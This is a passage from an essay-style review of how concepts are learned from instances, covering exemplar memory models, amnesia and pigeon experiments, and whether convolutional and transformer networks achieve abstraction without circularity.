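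Robert Nosofsky extended the theory by allowing some features to count more than others. He suggested that learners come to attend to the features that best separate the categories. If so, correction teaches a learner which similarities matter, which partly explains why she groups a brown dog with a white dog and not with a brown shoe. But she must already be able to respond to the features before she can learn to weigh them.

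### Hume's account as a calculation

Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, described a computer model called MINERVA 2 that stores only instances. Each experience leaves its own *trace*, a list of features marked +1, −1 or, if the feature is unknown, 0. Recall works as follows:

1. The model compares a cue, which is another list of features, with every trace. The similarity is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches, divided by the number of features that are filled in on either list.
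2. It cubes each similarity to find how strongly the cue activates that trace. Cubing gives close matches much more influence. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1.
3. It adds up the activations. The total serves as a signal of how familiar the cue is.
4. It multiplies each trace's features by that trace's activation and adds the results across traces, feature by feature. The resulting list is what the model recalls.

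Suppose, for example, that the model's memory holds six traces, each with eight features. Every feature is plus except for one minus in each trace, on the first feature in the first trace, the second feature in the second trace, and so on. The model has never stored the all-plus pattern.

| Cue | Similarity to the traces | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| All plus, never stored | 0.75 to all six | 6 × 0.422 = 2.53 |
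| One of the stored traces | 1 to itself, 0.5 to the other five | 1 + 5 × 0.125 = 1.63 |
| New pattern, minus only on the seventh feature | 0.5 to all six | 6 × 0.125 = 0.75 |

The unseen prototype is more familiar than any stored trace. The new pattern differs from the prototype by one feature, as the stored traces do, but its familiarity score is less than half of theirs because it has no trace of its own.

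The same memory can also fill in missing features. Suppose the last two features represent the sound of the word "dog" and the other six describe the animal. The word alone is then a cue with plus on features seven and eight and zeros elsewhere. It matches every trace on two features out of eight, so each similarity is 0.25 and each activation is about 0.016. All six traces have plus on the last two features, so the model returns 6 × 0.016, or about 0.094, for each of them. On each of the other features, five traces have plus and one has minus, which leaves 4 × 0.016, or about 0.063. All eight values are positive, so the word alone retrieves the all-plus animal, which the model was never shown.

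Suppose the first feature is having a tail, which one of the six remembered dogs lacked. A cue for "dog without a tail" has minus on the first feature and plus on the last two. This cue activates the tailless dog's trace at 0.053 and each of the others at 0.002. The model's output is then −0.043 for the tail and between 0.059 and 0.063 for every other feature, which is the pattern of the tailless dog. The same traces can produce a general pattern or a particular memory, depending on the cue.

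MINERVA 2 is close to Hume's account. Its traces act as a revival set, and the word makes the model ready to produce more than it has been given. The model uses the same memory to recognise dogs and to "imagine" them, the two abilities Price required for having a concept. But Hume thought a person imagines one particular dog, whereas MINERVA 2 recalls a blend, like a Galton composite, that the cue creates afresh each time.

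The blend is also hard to reconcile with Hume's idea that counterexamples "crowd in upon us". If someone claims that all dogs have tails, the word "dog" brings back a dog with a tail, and the exception does not come to mind. Hintzman compares this to a chorus drowning out one sour note. The tailless dog comes back only when the cue mentions the missing tail. A person using such a memory would have to look for exceptions deliberately, and the model does not explain what would prompt her to.

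Hintzman's own, larger simulations used three categories, with three, six and nine instances. Each instance had a 10-feature name and a 13-feature pattern that differed from its prototype in four places. In a fairly typical run with a nine-instance category, the name brought back a pattern that differed in sign from the prototype in only one place, so it resembled the prototype more than any stored instance did. Hintzman described this as retrieving an "abstract idea" that had never been stored. Jones (2018) discusses models of word meaning in which abstraction also arises only when the model retrieves particular episodes.

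The model also reproduced the results on forgetting. When Hintzman erased each stored feature with 75 per cent probability, accuracy fell less on the prototypes than on the stored instances. Classifying a stored instance depends heavily on one exact trace, while a prototype resembles several traces, so damage to any one of them affects it less. The slower forgetting of prototypes is therefore not evidence that people store them separately.

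The model fitted the results on variety less well, because it did better after training on less varied patterns. Hintzman answered that people in the experiments had trained until they reached a fixed standard, so those with more varied patterns had practised for longer. He cited later data by Homa and Cultice in which everyone practised the same amount, and the people who had learned the less varied patterns did better.

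In MINERVA 2, Hintzman assumed that people start with a large stock of basic features not acquired through experience, including abstract ones such as "same as" and "has as parts". He called this a rationalist view. The model therefore does not show that experience alone can produce general thought. An exemplar theory can do without stored prototypes, but it still needs some way of responding to likenesses before learning begins, as Price thought.

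The model also doesn't settle what the recalled features are like. Barsalou, Simmons and colleagues, in *Grounding conceptual knowledge in modality-specific systems*, argue that people recall them by partly re-enacting perception. For example, people mention roots more often when listing the features of a rolled-up lawn, where the roots would be visible, than when listing the features of a lawn. They are also quicker to confirm that a blender is loud after confirming that leaves rustle than after confirming that cranberries are tart. These results suggest that perceptual systems take part in thinking about kinds, but not that such thinking requires conscious images.

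### Evidence from amnesia

If people sort things by remembering instances, those who cannot remember instances should sort badly. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in 1993 with people who had amnesia. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* (Palmeri and Mack, 2015) describes their two tasks. In one, participants saw five random dot patterns eight times each and then picked them out from new patterns. In the other, they saw 40 distorted copies of one prototype and then judged whether new patterns belonged to the same category. The people with amnesia did much worse than other participants at recognising old patterns but about as well at judging category membership. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain learns categories with a system separate from the one that remembers particular items.

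Nosofsky and Safa Zaki replied in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals* that a single memory of exemplars could produce both results. Someone with poor memory may be unable to tell an old pattern from a similar new one, yet remember enough to tell a similar pattern from a random one. Nosofsky and Zaki tested people without amnesia after various delays, which weakened their memories, and the results closely matched Knowlton and Squire's. Curtis (2017) similarly simulated amnesia by making a model based on MINERVA 2 store each item less well.

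This reply is harder to apply to a patient who could not recognise a pattern even after seeing it 40 times in a row, but could sort new patterns by category. If he retained nothing about individual patterns, a weak memory for exemplars could not explain his success. But Palmeri and Mack point out that he could have learned the category during the test. Of its 84 patterns, 44 were versions of the prototype and so resembled one another, while the other 40 were random. Palmeri and Flanery told volunteers who had seen no dot patterns that they had been shown some subliminally. The volunteers could not tell "old" patterns from new ones, but they judged category membership as well as people who had studied the patterns. They had learned the category during the test, probably by remembering the last few patterns, which people with amnesia can also do.

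Learning during the test can even create a false prototype. When researchers filled the test with close variants of one arbitrary distorted pattern, participants accepted that pattern 71 per cent of the time and the true prototype only 58 per cent.

*A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* reports that people with amnesia also do worse than others when they have to learn two categories instead of one, or sort paintings by artist. They can learn some categories, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so using a system for storing abstractions.

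### Why behaviour may not settle the question

In 1990 Lawrence Barsalou argued that behaviour alone may not show whether people store abstractions or exemplars. A theory of what people store yields predictions only when combined with a theory of how they use it. An abstraction can record more than an average, such as how much the instances vary and which features occur together, and someone who stores exemplars can work out the same information when needed. With suitable assumptions about use, abstraction and exemplar theories may therefore predict the same responses.

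The six traces show this when the cubing is left out. The all-plus cue has a similarity of 0.75 to each trace, for a total of 4.5. The sum of the traces is a single list with 4 for each of the first six features and 6 for each of the last two. Multiplying each feature of the cue by the corresponding number in this list, adding the results and dividing by eight also gives 4.5. The two methods agree for every other complete pattern too, so no test of familiarity could tell them apart.

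When the model cubes the similarities, a single sum is no longer enough, but a richer summary is. If P*ⱼ* is feature *j* of the cue and T*ᵢⱼ* is feature *j* of trace *i*, then

Σ*ᵢ* (Σ*ⱼ* P*ⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ*)³ = Σ*ⱼₖₗ* P*ⱼ*P*ₖ*P*ₗ* (Σ*ᵢ* T*ᵢⱼ*T*ᵢₖ*T*ᵢₗ*).

Dividing either side by 8³ gives the familiarity score. The left side compares the cue with each trace separately. The last bracket on the right is a total over all the traces and records only how features go together in threes. A system could keep these totals, forget every instance, and still produce the same scores. In an earlier theory by Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth, people store only how often each combination of features occurs in a category. Hintzman notes that this theory makes many of the same predictions as exemplar theories.

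Experiments can still rule out particular theories. Medin and Schaffer's results count against the theory that people store only an average, with no record of which features occur together. But a theory can fit people's choices well and still be wrong about how they made them. Palmeri and Mack describe simulated participants that remembered only the previous item and its category. They put the next item in the same category if it looked similar and in the other category if it looked different. A prototype theory fitted their choices better than an exemplar theory did, although they had stored neither prototypes nor a collection of exemplars.

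Barsalou's argument allows that evidence from the brain could help. Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, scanned 62 people while they sorted dot patterns. A prototype theory fitted the choices of 12 people better, an exemplar theory fitted those of 20 better, and neither was clearly better for the other 30. Blank and Bayer found brain activity related to similarity to the prototype, mainly in visual and parietal areas, and activity related to similarity to the exemplars in areas that included the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Some people showed both. This suggests that people may learn categories in different ways. But activity that tracks similarity to a prototype need not come from a stored prototype, because comparing new patterns with many exemplars could produce it too.

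Building a network and inspecting it doesn't settle how people learn, because whether the network abstracts depends on how the researchers designed it. Collier explains that a network with many units in its middle layer can store the training patterns separately, while one with few units has to compress them.

This is a serious obstacle to testing the theory that a concept is a stored general idea. It matters less to a dispositional account, because two people who would recognise and recall the same things in every circumstance have the same abilities, even if one stores totals and the other stores instances. In Kenny's terms, the two kinds of storage are different vehicles of the same abilities.

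### Pigeons and pictures

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported in 1964 that they had trained pigeons to peck for food when a photograph showed a person. The people in the photographs varied in appearance and position, and objects often hid part of them. The birds also pecked more at new photographs with people than at new photographs without. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable obtained similar results with trees, bodies of water and a particular woman. They argued that no single common feature explained the birds' success with trees, since the birds responded to trees that were not green or leafy, and pictures without trees could contain plenty of green.

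Pigeons can also memorise pictures. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene taught them to sort 320 photographs into two arbitrary sets. Such memory could explain a bird's success with the training pictures, but success with new ones requires some sensitivity to what the pictures share. An exemplar theory could explain both if the birds compare new pictures with remembered ones. Aydin and Pearce found in 1994 that pigeons could respond more strongly to a prototype they had never seen than to the training patterns. They attributed this to generalisation from the separate training patterns rather than to a stored prototype.

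In 1995 Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues trained pigeons to distinguish paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso. The birds also succeeded with paintings they had not seen before. Those trained to peck at Monets extended the response to Cézanne and Renoir, and those trained to peck at Picassos extended it to Braque and Matisse. Turning the paintings upside down disrupted the birds' performance with the Monets but not with the Picassos. Watanabe suggested that the birds might have been responding to the objects in the Monets but not to those in the Picassos. This is possible, but turning a painting upside down also moves its colours and textures, so the result does not show that a pigeon saw a river or a haystack.

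Other researchers altered pictures to find out which features the birds used. John Cerella trained pigeons to respond to the cartoon character Charlie Brown and found that they responded just as readily when he had rearranged the head, body and legs. Nikolaus Troje and colleagues found that pigeons told photographs of men's faces from women's mainly by surface texture and colour, and made little use of shape. When Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant trained monkeys to pick out pictures of people, some of the monkeys' mistakes involved patches of red, including a slice of watermelon. An animal can therefore sort new pictures well while relying on features that have little to do with what makes something a person.

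A bird may respond to the right features in a picture without connecting the picture with the object it shows. Watanabe tested this in 1993 by training pigeons to tell food from non-food, some with real objects and others with photographs. The birds transferred what they had learned from objects to photographs and from photographs to objects. Birds that had learned an arbitrary division of the same items did not, so remembering individual items was not enough for transfer.

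Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber used a more demanding test in 2006. They trained pigeons with pictures of people that lacked certain parts, such as the head, and then showed them the missing parts alone. The birds tended to treat these parts as belonging with the pictures of people. They presumably connected the pictures with real people they had seen, and in a later comparison Aust and Huber found that the result depended on that experience. This comes closer than sorting does to Price's second test of having a concept, because the birds used knowledge of a part that the training pictures did not show. But the birds could see the part when they responded, so they did not have to think of it in its absence.

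A bird's success in training does not show whether it has learned a category or memorised the examples, so researchers also need to test it with new ones. In 2015 Richard Levenson, Edward Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons on medical images. The birds learned to tell cancerous from healthy breast tissue in microscope images and did well with new samples. They also learned to classify suspicious masses in mammograms, a task that people find difficult, but they had only memorised the training images and failed with new ones.

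Wasserman has since compared pigeons with machine learning directly. In *The pigeon as a machine* (2023), Brandon Turner and Wasserman report experiments in which pigeons sorted figures such as lines of various widths and angles, and rings divided into sections. The birds pecked one of two buttons and received food if they were right. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 95 per cent on the easier tasks and from about 55 to 68 per cent on a harder one. Some categories could not be separated by any simple rule about a single feature.

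Turner and Wasserman found that a simple computer model could account for the birds' learning. The model links its input about a figure to each possible response. After each choice, it compares the predicted reward with the actual one and adjusts the links to reduce the difference. Engineers train artificial neural networks on the same principle of error correction. Turner and Wasserman argue that pigeons learn these categories in much the same way, without forming rules.

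The comparison supports the view that a learner can acquire a category from instances without a definition or an explicit rule. It does not show that pigeons and current image-recognising networks find the same features in photographs, because the experiments used simple figures that differed in a few measurable ways. Researchers could give the model a line's width and angle, but no one knows how to describe every photograph of a tree with a few such measurements. A pigeon looking at the photograph, or a network trained on its pixels, has to find features that distinguish trees from other things.

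## How trained networks get from instances to categories, and whether the process is circular

A computer receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, which give the colour or brightness of each *pixel*, or small dot, in the image. These numbers are a poor guide to what kind of object the photograph shows. Two photographs of the same chair, taken from the front and from above, can match less closely, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a chair and a table taken from the same angle. Engineers used to deal with this by designing useful features by hand. Since about 2012 they have mostly let networks find features during training, which has worked much better.

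Buckner argues that the networks behind this success carry out *transformational abstraction*, which means they convert representations of instances, step by step, into forms that tolerate *nuisance variation*. Nuisance variation consists of differences in position, size, pose or lighting that do not affect what kind of thing is in the picture. He thinks transformational abstraction explains how a mind could get from instances to a category, which troubled Locke, and from a category back to suitable instances, which Hume thought nobody could explain.

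### Similarity as distance

If a machine describes every picture by the same list of features, each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the distance between two points measures how much the pictures differ. When the features are raw pixels, the points for chairs are scattered among the points for tables and beds, because changing the viewpoint can alter the pixels more than replacing a chair with a table. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust compared the categories to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. No straight cut through the ball separates the sheets, but they would be easy to separate once flattened.

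On Buckner's account, each layer of a network moves the points into a new space where things of one kind lie closer together. Triangles only have to end up nearer to one another than to, say, a square whose sides have the same length and tilt; they can still be at different points.

Pictures of two pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), can show how this works. Let the category be pictures with a contrast, 01 and 10, which leaves 00 and 11 outside it. If one pixel gives the horizontal position and the other the vertical, the four pictures are the corners of a square, with the two members of the category diagonally opposite. No straight line can separate the members from the other two pictures. 01 is also closer to 00 and 11 (1 unit each) than to the other member, 10 (√2, or about 1.4 units).

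Replacing each picture with the size of the difference between its two pixels turns both members of the category into 1 and both of the others into 0, so any cut between 0 and 1 separates them. This is like folding the square along the diagonal from 00 to 11, which brings the other two corners together.

Buckner uses this idea to define degrees of abstraction. One way of representing things is more abstract than another, relative to a range of sorting tasks, if it is more tolerant of the nuisance variation in those tasks. The definition doesn't mention what is in anyone's mind, and it applies to a pigeon as easily as to a network.

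### A filter that ignores position

Buckner's examples are *deep convolutional networks*. "Deep" means that they have many layers, from five to 250 or more. Their design goes back to work on the visual cortex of cats in the early 1960s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found some cells that responded to an edge in one particular place and others that responded to the same edge over a wider area. Three operations do most of the work:

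1. The network slides a *filter*, a small pattern of numbers, across the picture. At each place it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixels under them and adds the results.
2. It sets any negative result to zero.
3. It takes the largest result from each group of neighbouring places and discards the rest. This is *max-pooling*.

For example, the filter (−1, +1) subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. A strip of eight pixels has seven pairs of neighbours, so the filter gives seven outputs. In the last column, the network has taken the maximum of the first four outputs.

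| Strip | Filter outputs | Negatives set to zero | Maximum of first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00111111 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 00011111 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 11000000 | 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two strips change from dark to bright at different places, and both give 1. The third changes from bright to dark and gives 0. For these strips, the network's output depends on the direction of the change, not its position.

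The three operations also change which strips count as alike. The strip 01111111 differs from the uniformly bright strip 11111111 in one pixel and from 00001111 in three, yet 01111111 and 00001111 both give 1, while the uniform strip gives 0. The edge can shift only within the first four places, so 00000111, whose edge is just outside them, gives 0. A second group covering the last three outputs would detect this edge, and a later layer could combine the two groups.

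What a network pools determines which differences it discards. The mirror-image filter (+1, −1) gives a 1 for 11000000. If the network took the maximum over both filters, all three strips in the table would give 1, discarding the direction of the change as well as its position. That helps with tracing outlines, but it makes a bright shape on a dark background indistinguishable from a dark shape on a bright one. Which differences should be discarded depends on what has to be told apart. Someone reading handwriting should ignore a slight tilt, but if she ignored half a turn, she could not tell a 6 from a 9.

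In a real network, training sets the numbers in the filters. Each layer filters the outputs of the layer before, so the network can build corners out of edges and shapes out of corners. The engineers decide in advance that the same filter will apply everywhere in the picture and that pooling will discard exact positions. These decisions amount to assumptions about the world, and training can't correct them if they are false. In one calculation that Buckner cites, they make detecting edges about 60,000 times more efficient than it would be in an older kind of network. With unlimited units, older networks could approximate any continuous function, but nobody could train them to do so in practice.

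The design makes abstraction easier to learn but does not guarantee it. Buckner's survey article *Deep Learning* gives two reasons for caution. The design has no special advantage when one object partly hides another or when the lighting changes. Deep networks, like pigeons, can also memorise arbitrary groupings, even when the training set is very large and labelled at random. Engineers therefore make memorising harder, for example by shifting the training pictures slightly or switching off random units during training.

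### From instances to categories, and back

Locke said that the general idea of a triangle must be "all and none" of the particular kinds at once. Buckner suggests that such an idea could be a region in a network's transformed space. The region covers triangles of every shape but has no angles of its own, so it is not itself any particular kind of triangle. Berkeley's failure to find such an idea in his own mind would not count against it, because the region is not an image and is not available to introspection.

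This is a coherent reading of a difficult passage, but it brings Locke closer to his opponents than Buckner suggests. When a network processes a picture of a triangle, the result is a single point. The rest of the region consists of points that *other* triangles would produce. Saying that the network has the region therefore describes how it is disposed to respond. Shea, in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, likewise describes a basic deep network as trained to have a large set of dispositions to produce certain outputs for certain inputs. In Kenny's terms, Buckner has described a vehicle for an ability to sort triangles, in far more detail than Hume or Price could.

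To get from a category back to instances, Buckner proposes that a system could run the transformations in reverse. This is hard in the strip example because an output of 1 fits every strip with a dark-to-bright edge in one of the first four places, so nobody could recover the original strip from it. Buckner accepts that max-pooling loses information and offers two remedies. A system can fill in likely details using general assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar contrast, or engineers can add layers that they train separately to generate pictures. He also cites evidence that less information is lost than one would expect. In networks trained to recognise objects, information about an object's nuisance properties, such as its position, was most accessible in the deepest layers, perhaps because these properties are easier to represent after the object itself has been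 represented.

His main illustration is a 2015 network by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues that draws chairs, including new ones intermediate between two it had learned. But the researchers trained that network to draw, and its input specified which chair to draw and from what angle. The example shows that a network can produce an instance from a description, but it doesn't show that a network which recognises chairs can produce one by working backwards.

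Hume's account also needs more than a supply of instances. When someone claims that all triangles have equal angles, a triangle with unequal angles has to come to mind. A generator of random triangles would soon produce one, because nearly all of them would have unequal angles. But if the claim were that all dogs have tails, a generator of random dogs might produce hundreds before it produced one without a tail. Something must still direct the generator towards the exceptions, and Hume attributed this to a magical faculty.

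The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf makes a related criticism of Buckner's later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, posted in 2025. He takes up a problem that Jerry Fodor raised for Hume. If people associate bells with food, something must explain how the thought of a bell brings on the thought of food. Buckner had appealed to image-generating networks, but Weiskopf objects that these go from the general idea of a bell to a picture of a particular bell, which does not explain why anyone would then think of food.

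He is right about the generators, but networks can address Fodor's problem in another way. Training changes the strength of the connections between units, and through these changes past pairings continue to affect the network. The association then comes from ordinary learning rather than imagination. Weiskopf mentions in a note that Fodor himself described a solution of this kind.

Weiskopf also argues that networks fail to combine ideas properly, citing a 2023 study in which the image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the wrong relation between two objects. Even if later systems had the same fault, the criticism would apply to Buckner's account of imagination, not to transformational abstraction, because a system may sort chairs and spheres perfectly and still confuse a chair behind a sphere with a sphere behind a chair. Buckner had also presented abstraction in 2018 as only one component of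 intelligence.

Buckner credits networks with representations of categories but not with concepts that have shared standards of correctness. If a network's region for dogs includes some foxes, that is a mistake by the standards of the people who labelled the pictures, but nothing in the region itself makes it one. He also leaves open whether these networks could learn to recognise number or logical validity. To recognise number, a system would have to tolerate far more than changes of position and size, because a group of five remains a group of five however one rearranges or replaces its members.

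### Networks without built-in filters

Buckner's 2018 explanation relies on filters and pooling, but most leading systems are now *transformers*, which need neither. A transformer for images cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates each list with information from the other patches, using the patches' contents to calculate how much weight to give each one. This weighting is called *attention*. The design does little to ensure that the system treats a dog on the left of a picture the same way as a dog on the right.

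In 2020, Dosovitskiy and another group of colleagues introduced such a system. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on about 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on between 14 million and 300 million. Convolution is therefore not necessary for learning to sort pictures, but it reduces the number of pictures needed, because a system without it has to learn from examples what is built into a convolutional network.

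Programs that play the board game Go are a similar case. Buckner points out that AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had to recognise patterns of stones when they were rotated or reflected. The developers helped its successor, AlphaGo Zero, do this by adding rotated and reflected copies of each position to its training data. They gave the next program, AlphaZero, no such copies, and it still became at least as strong.

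Buckner's definition of abstraction still applies after these changes, because it concerns how much variation a representation tolerates, not how a system comes to tolerate it. His claim about the mechanism is now true of one successful design among others. *Deeply Rational Machines* (Buckner 2023), a preprint from the later book, attributes recent advances to added functions that resemble memory, imagination and attention as earlier philosophers described them. This account covers more systems, but it no longer explains the success of all of them by a single process.

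### What abstraction starts from

Both convolutional networks and transformers begin with numbers that already describe the picture. Laurence and Margolis argue that any account of abstraction has to begin with something like this, and that the starting point will already be general. Their snowball example is part of a longer argument, which considers four models of what a mind without general representations might start with when it acquires the idea of white:

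- **An object and its features.** The mind represents a snowball as *that*, cold, round and white, so it already has the idea of white.
- **Objects alone.** The mind represents three snowballs only as *this*, *this* and *this*, and has no reason to group them. Even if it did, the group would not extend to milk, and nothing would make it a group of white things and not of round ones.
- **Particular properties.** Some philosophers believe in *tropes*, properties that belong to only one thing, such as the whiteness of this snowball as distinct from the whiteness of that one. The mind would have to notice that the two whitenesses are alike. If it does this with a general idea of likeness, it already has a general idea, and not a helpful one, since any two things are alike in countless ways. If each likeness is itself a trope, three snowballs produce three separate likenesses, and the mind must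 notice that these are alike too, and so on without end.
- **Whole situations.** The mind has a single representation for a thing's being cold, round and white, with no separate parts for the three features. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, more than a million trillion trillion, and each would need its own representation. The mind would also have no way to pick out the whiteness.

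They infer from the failure of all four models that some general representations are innate. They admit that abstraction might instead begin with purely causal effects of things on the senses, without any representations, but find this mysterious without an explanation of how it works.

A convolutional network shows how a system can get from very specific general representations to broader ones, which is what Laurence and Margolis themselves think abstraction does. Every step from pixels to categories is ordinary arithmetic, but the network does not explain how general representations could come from purely particular ones, because its inputs are already general in the sense that matters to Laurence and Margolis. Any number of pictures can share a brightness of 0.8 at a certain place. Engineers even decided which colours the network could tell apart when they designed digital cameras to record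 red, green and blue light in imitation of the human eye.

They base their own account on W. V. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969). A learner starts out able to tell apart many shades of colour, and some shades strike her as more alike than others. She learns which part of this range the word "white" covers when other people approve or correct her use of it. In a network, the pixel values correspond to the shades, the design makes the network treat some pictures as more alike than others from the start, and training picks out the region that each category covers.

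Buckner agrees with nativists that no mind begins as a blank slate, but they disagree about whether the starting equipment must be specialised for particular subjects, such as number or other people, or can be general-purpose. Laurence and Margolis think that abstraction is compatible with either view, and the answer may vary from one subject to another. They use colour as an example. The Berinmo people of Papua New Guinea have five basic colour terms, one of which covers yellow and many shades that English speakers call green, so learning must settle some boundaries. But four-month-old infants who had grown bored with a shade of blue looked longer at a green than at another blue, although both were equally far from the original in wavelength. This suggests that some colour boundaries exist before a child learns words for them.

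### Husserl's regress

*Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* (Lopes, 2023) applies to networks an argument that Edmund Husserl made against the whole empiricist theory of abstraction in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). A red triangle resembles a red square in one way and a green triangle in another, so it belongs to two groups of similar things. We then have to explain what makes one of these the group of red things. If we answer that its members resemble one another in the same way as some earlier things did, we have appealed to another resemblance, which needs the same explanation. The regress stops only if we say that the things are alike *in being red*, but that uses the idea we were trying to explain.

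Lopes argues that this applies to convolutional networks because their contents are similarities at every layer. Pooling summarises similar features, and later layers summarise those summaries. The researchers who built AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 began the present period of AI, measured the similarity of two pictures by the distance between the lists of 4,096 numbers the network produced for them. In Lopes's view, such a network can represent something as dog-like but never as a dog.

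He is right that similarity presupposes sameness of some kind. To calculate the distance between two lists of numbers, a computer subtracts each number in one from the number in the same position in the other, which makes sense only if both numbers measure the same thing. The network's wiring ensures that they do, since the same unit produces both. The filter (−1, +1) likewise responds alike to two strips that have a dark-to-bright edge, without any prior idea of an edge. The regress arises if a learner must *represent* how things are alike before responding to the likeness. Price and Quine avoided it by supposing that some likenesses simply affect us from the start, and a network avoids it in the same way.

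Lopes could reply that this explains sorting but not concepts. He follows Quine in holding that a thinker represents objects only if it can use identity and quantification. It must be able, for instance, to ask whether the dog at the gate is the same dog as yesterday or another that looks like it, and to think about *every* dog or *two* dogs. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis make a similar point with the baseball player Derek Jeter. A network can learn to group similar pictures of him without representing him as one individual. This is a good reason to deny that a picture-sorting network has the concept of a dog. But it concerns what the network can do with its categories, and leaves open whether the network could acquire them from instances without circularity.

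Lopes proposes that minds have two systems, one that learns similarities and another that thinks in discrete symbols, as in a language of thought. When the learned representation comes close enough to what dogs have in common, it triggers the symbol DOG. This may describe people correctly, but it does not remove the difficulty, because something must still make a certain set of similarities trigger DOG rather than a symbol for dogs and foxes together. Lopes accepts that engineers uninterested in the logical side of concepts can ignore his argument.

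### Labels and other sources of similarity

A network's design determines only the most general ways in which it treats things as similar. Tolerance for changes in position helps it recognize dogs, chairs and letters equally, but does not determine that a chihuahua belongs with a wolfhound and not with a fox. In the networks Buckner discussed, that grouping came from the labels. If engineers had labelled the same photographs "indoors" and "outdoors", a network of the same design would have learned to sort them by features such as walls, whether or not they showed dogs.

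ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, includes a standard set of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, around 120 of which are dog breeds. The categories came from a database of English nouns. A network trained on these pictures therefore learns from distinctions that people had already drawn and named.

The network's own learning is not circular, because a label is only a position in its list of outputs. It can learn which pictures go with position 207 without knowing what anything means. But the labels come from people who already have the concepts, so the network's success shows how a learner could acquire a category from such people, not how anyone first acquired the concept. Children are partly in the same position, since adults name things for them, though children get far fewer labelled examples.

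*Self-supervised* training replaces human labels with a task that a computer can check by itself. In a method Ting Chen and colleagues published in 2020, the computer makes two altered copies of each photograph. Training then adjusts the network so that it places copies of the same photograph close together and copies of different photographs far apart.

The researchers still decide how to alter the copies, and this determines what the network will ignore. Chen and colleagues found that cropping was not enough, because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours and a network could match them by colour alone. When they distorted the colours as well, the network learned features that were more useful for recognising objects. This choice relies on knowing that a dog is still a dog under a different tint, and it would be a bad choice for sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, where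 colour matters. Other methods require fewer such decisions. One is to hide most of a picture and train the network to fill in the hidden part.

A network can learn to group things of the same kind without labels. In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues trained a transformer on ImageNet photographs without their labels. They then classified each new photograph by the labels of the photographs nearest to it in the network's space, and got 78.3 per cent right across 1,000 categories. The network must have formed most of the groups during training, before the labels were used to name them.

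But people had also influenced the photographs. Someone had photographed each dog, usually near the middle of the picture, and put the picture online, and the makers of ImageNet had then searched for pictures of dogs. Two crops of such a photograph are therefore likely to show parts of the same animal. People help language models even more. These models train without labels, but most words in their training text are already general. A model that learns from millions of sentences with the word "dog" does not have to discover that spaniels and terriers have something in common, because the writers have called them by the same name.

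### Learning from one child's experience

A fairer test would use the instances that a child meets. Weiskopf requires this of anyone who uses networks to support empiricism, and he warns that adjusting the training data until a network succeeds would violate this condition. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues came closer to meeting it. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to him. The recordings covered about 1 per cent of his waking life in that period.

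The part of the network that processed images had first trained on the child's video without words. Vong and colleagues then trained the whole system to place each frame close to the words spoken at about the same time and far from words spoken at other times. These pairings are much less helpful than labels, because a parent may say "ball" when the ball is under the sofa, or talk about lunch while the child looks at the cat.

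The researchers tested the network by giving it a word and four frames from the child's video and recording which frame it matched with the word. It chose correctly about 62 per cent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A network trained with the words shuffled, so that they no longer matched the frames, did little better than chance. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on a plain white background, the original network was right about 35 per cent of the time. It could therefore apply what it had learned to objects from outside the child's home, but only to a limited extent.

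Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake, who also worked on that study, trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video without the words. To find out what the networks had learned, they then used labels to train a simple classifier on the networks' outputs. On average, the best networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, and video from two other children gave similar results. In 2025 Xueyi Ke and colleagues reported that Vong's network also had internal units that responded to kinds of things outside its vocabulary.

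These networks began with no knowledge of cats or balls, so their success supports Buckner's claim that general-purpose learning can produce categories. But Vong and colleagues used a convolutional network and trained it on the assumption that things seen and heard together belong together, so it did not start from nothing. Whatever makes infants look at faces and handle objects had also already selected the instances the network learned from. The camera moved with the child's head, so it recorded what he turned towards, and a toy he picked up filled much of the picture.

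In 2024, Bria Long and colleagues published a larger collection of video from young children, several hundred hours in all. They found that networks improved with more of this video but still did worse than networks trained on the selected material ordinarily used, especially at visual tasks. Children learn well from the same kind of experience. They may have innate structure that the networks lack, as Laurence and Margolis would expect, but they also touch things, move around them and ask what they are called, and none of that is in the video.

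## Tests of what trained systems recognise

Suppose every apple in a network's training pictures is red and every pear is green. The network learns to label both correctly, and it does equally well with new pictures of red apples and green pears. It may be telling them apart by shape or by colour, and its score would be the same either way. A picture of a green apple would help show which, because the network would label it "apple" if it were using shape and "pear" if it were using colour.

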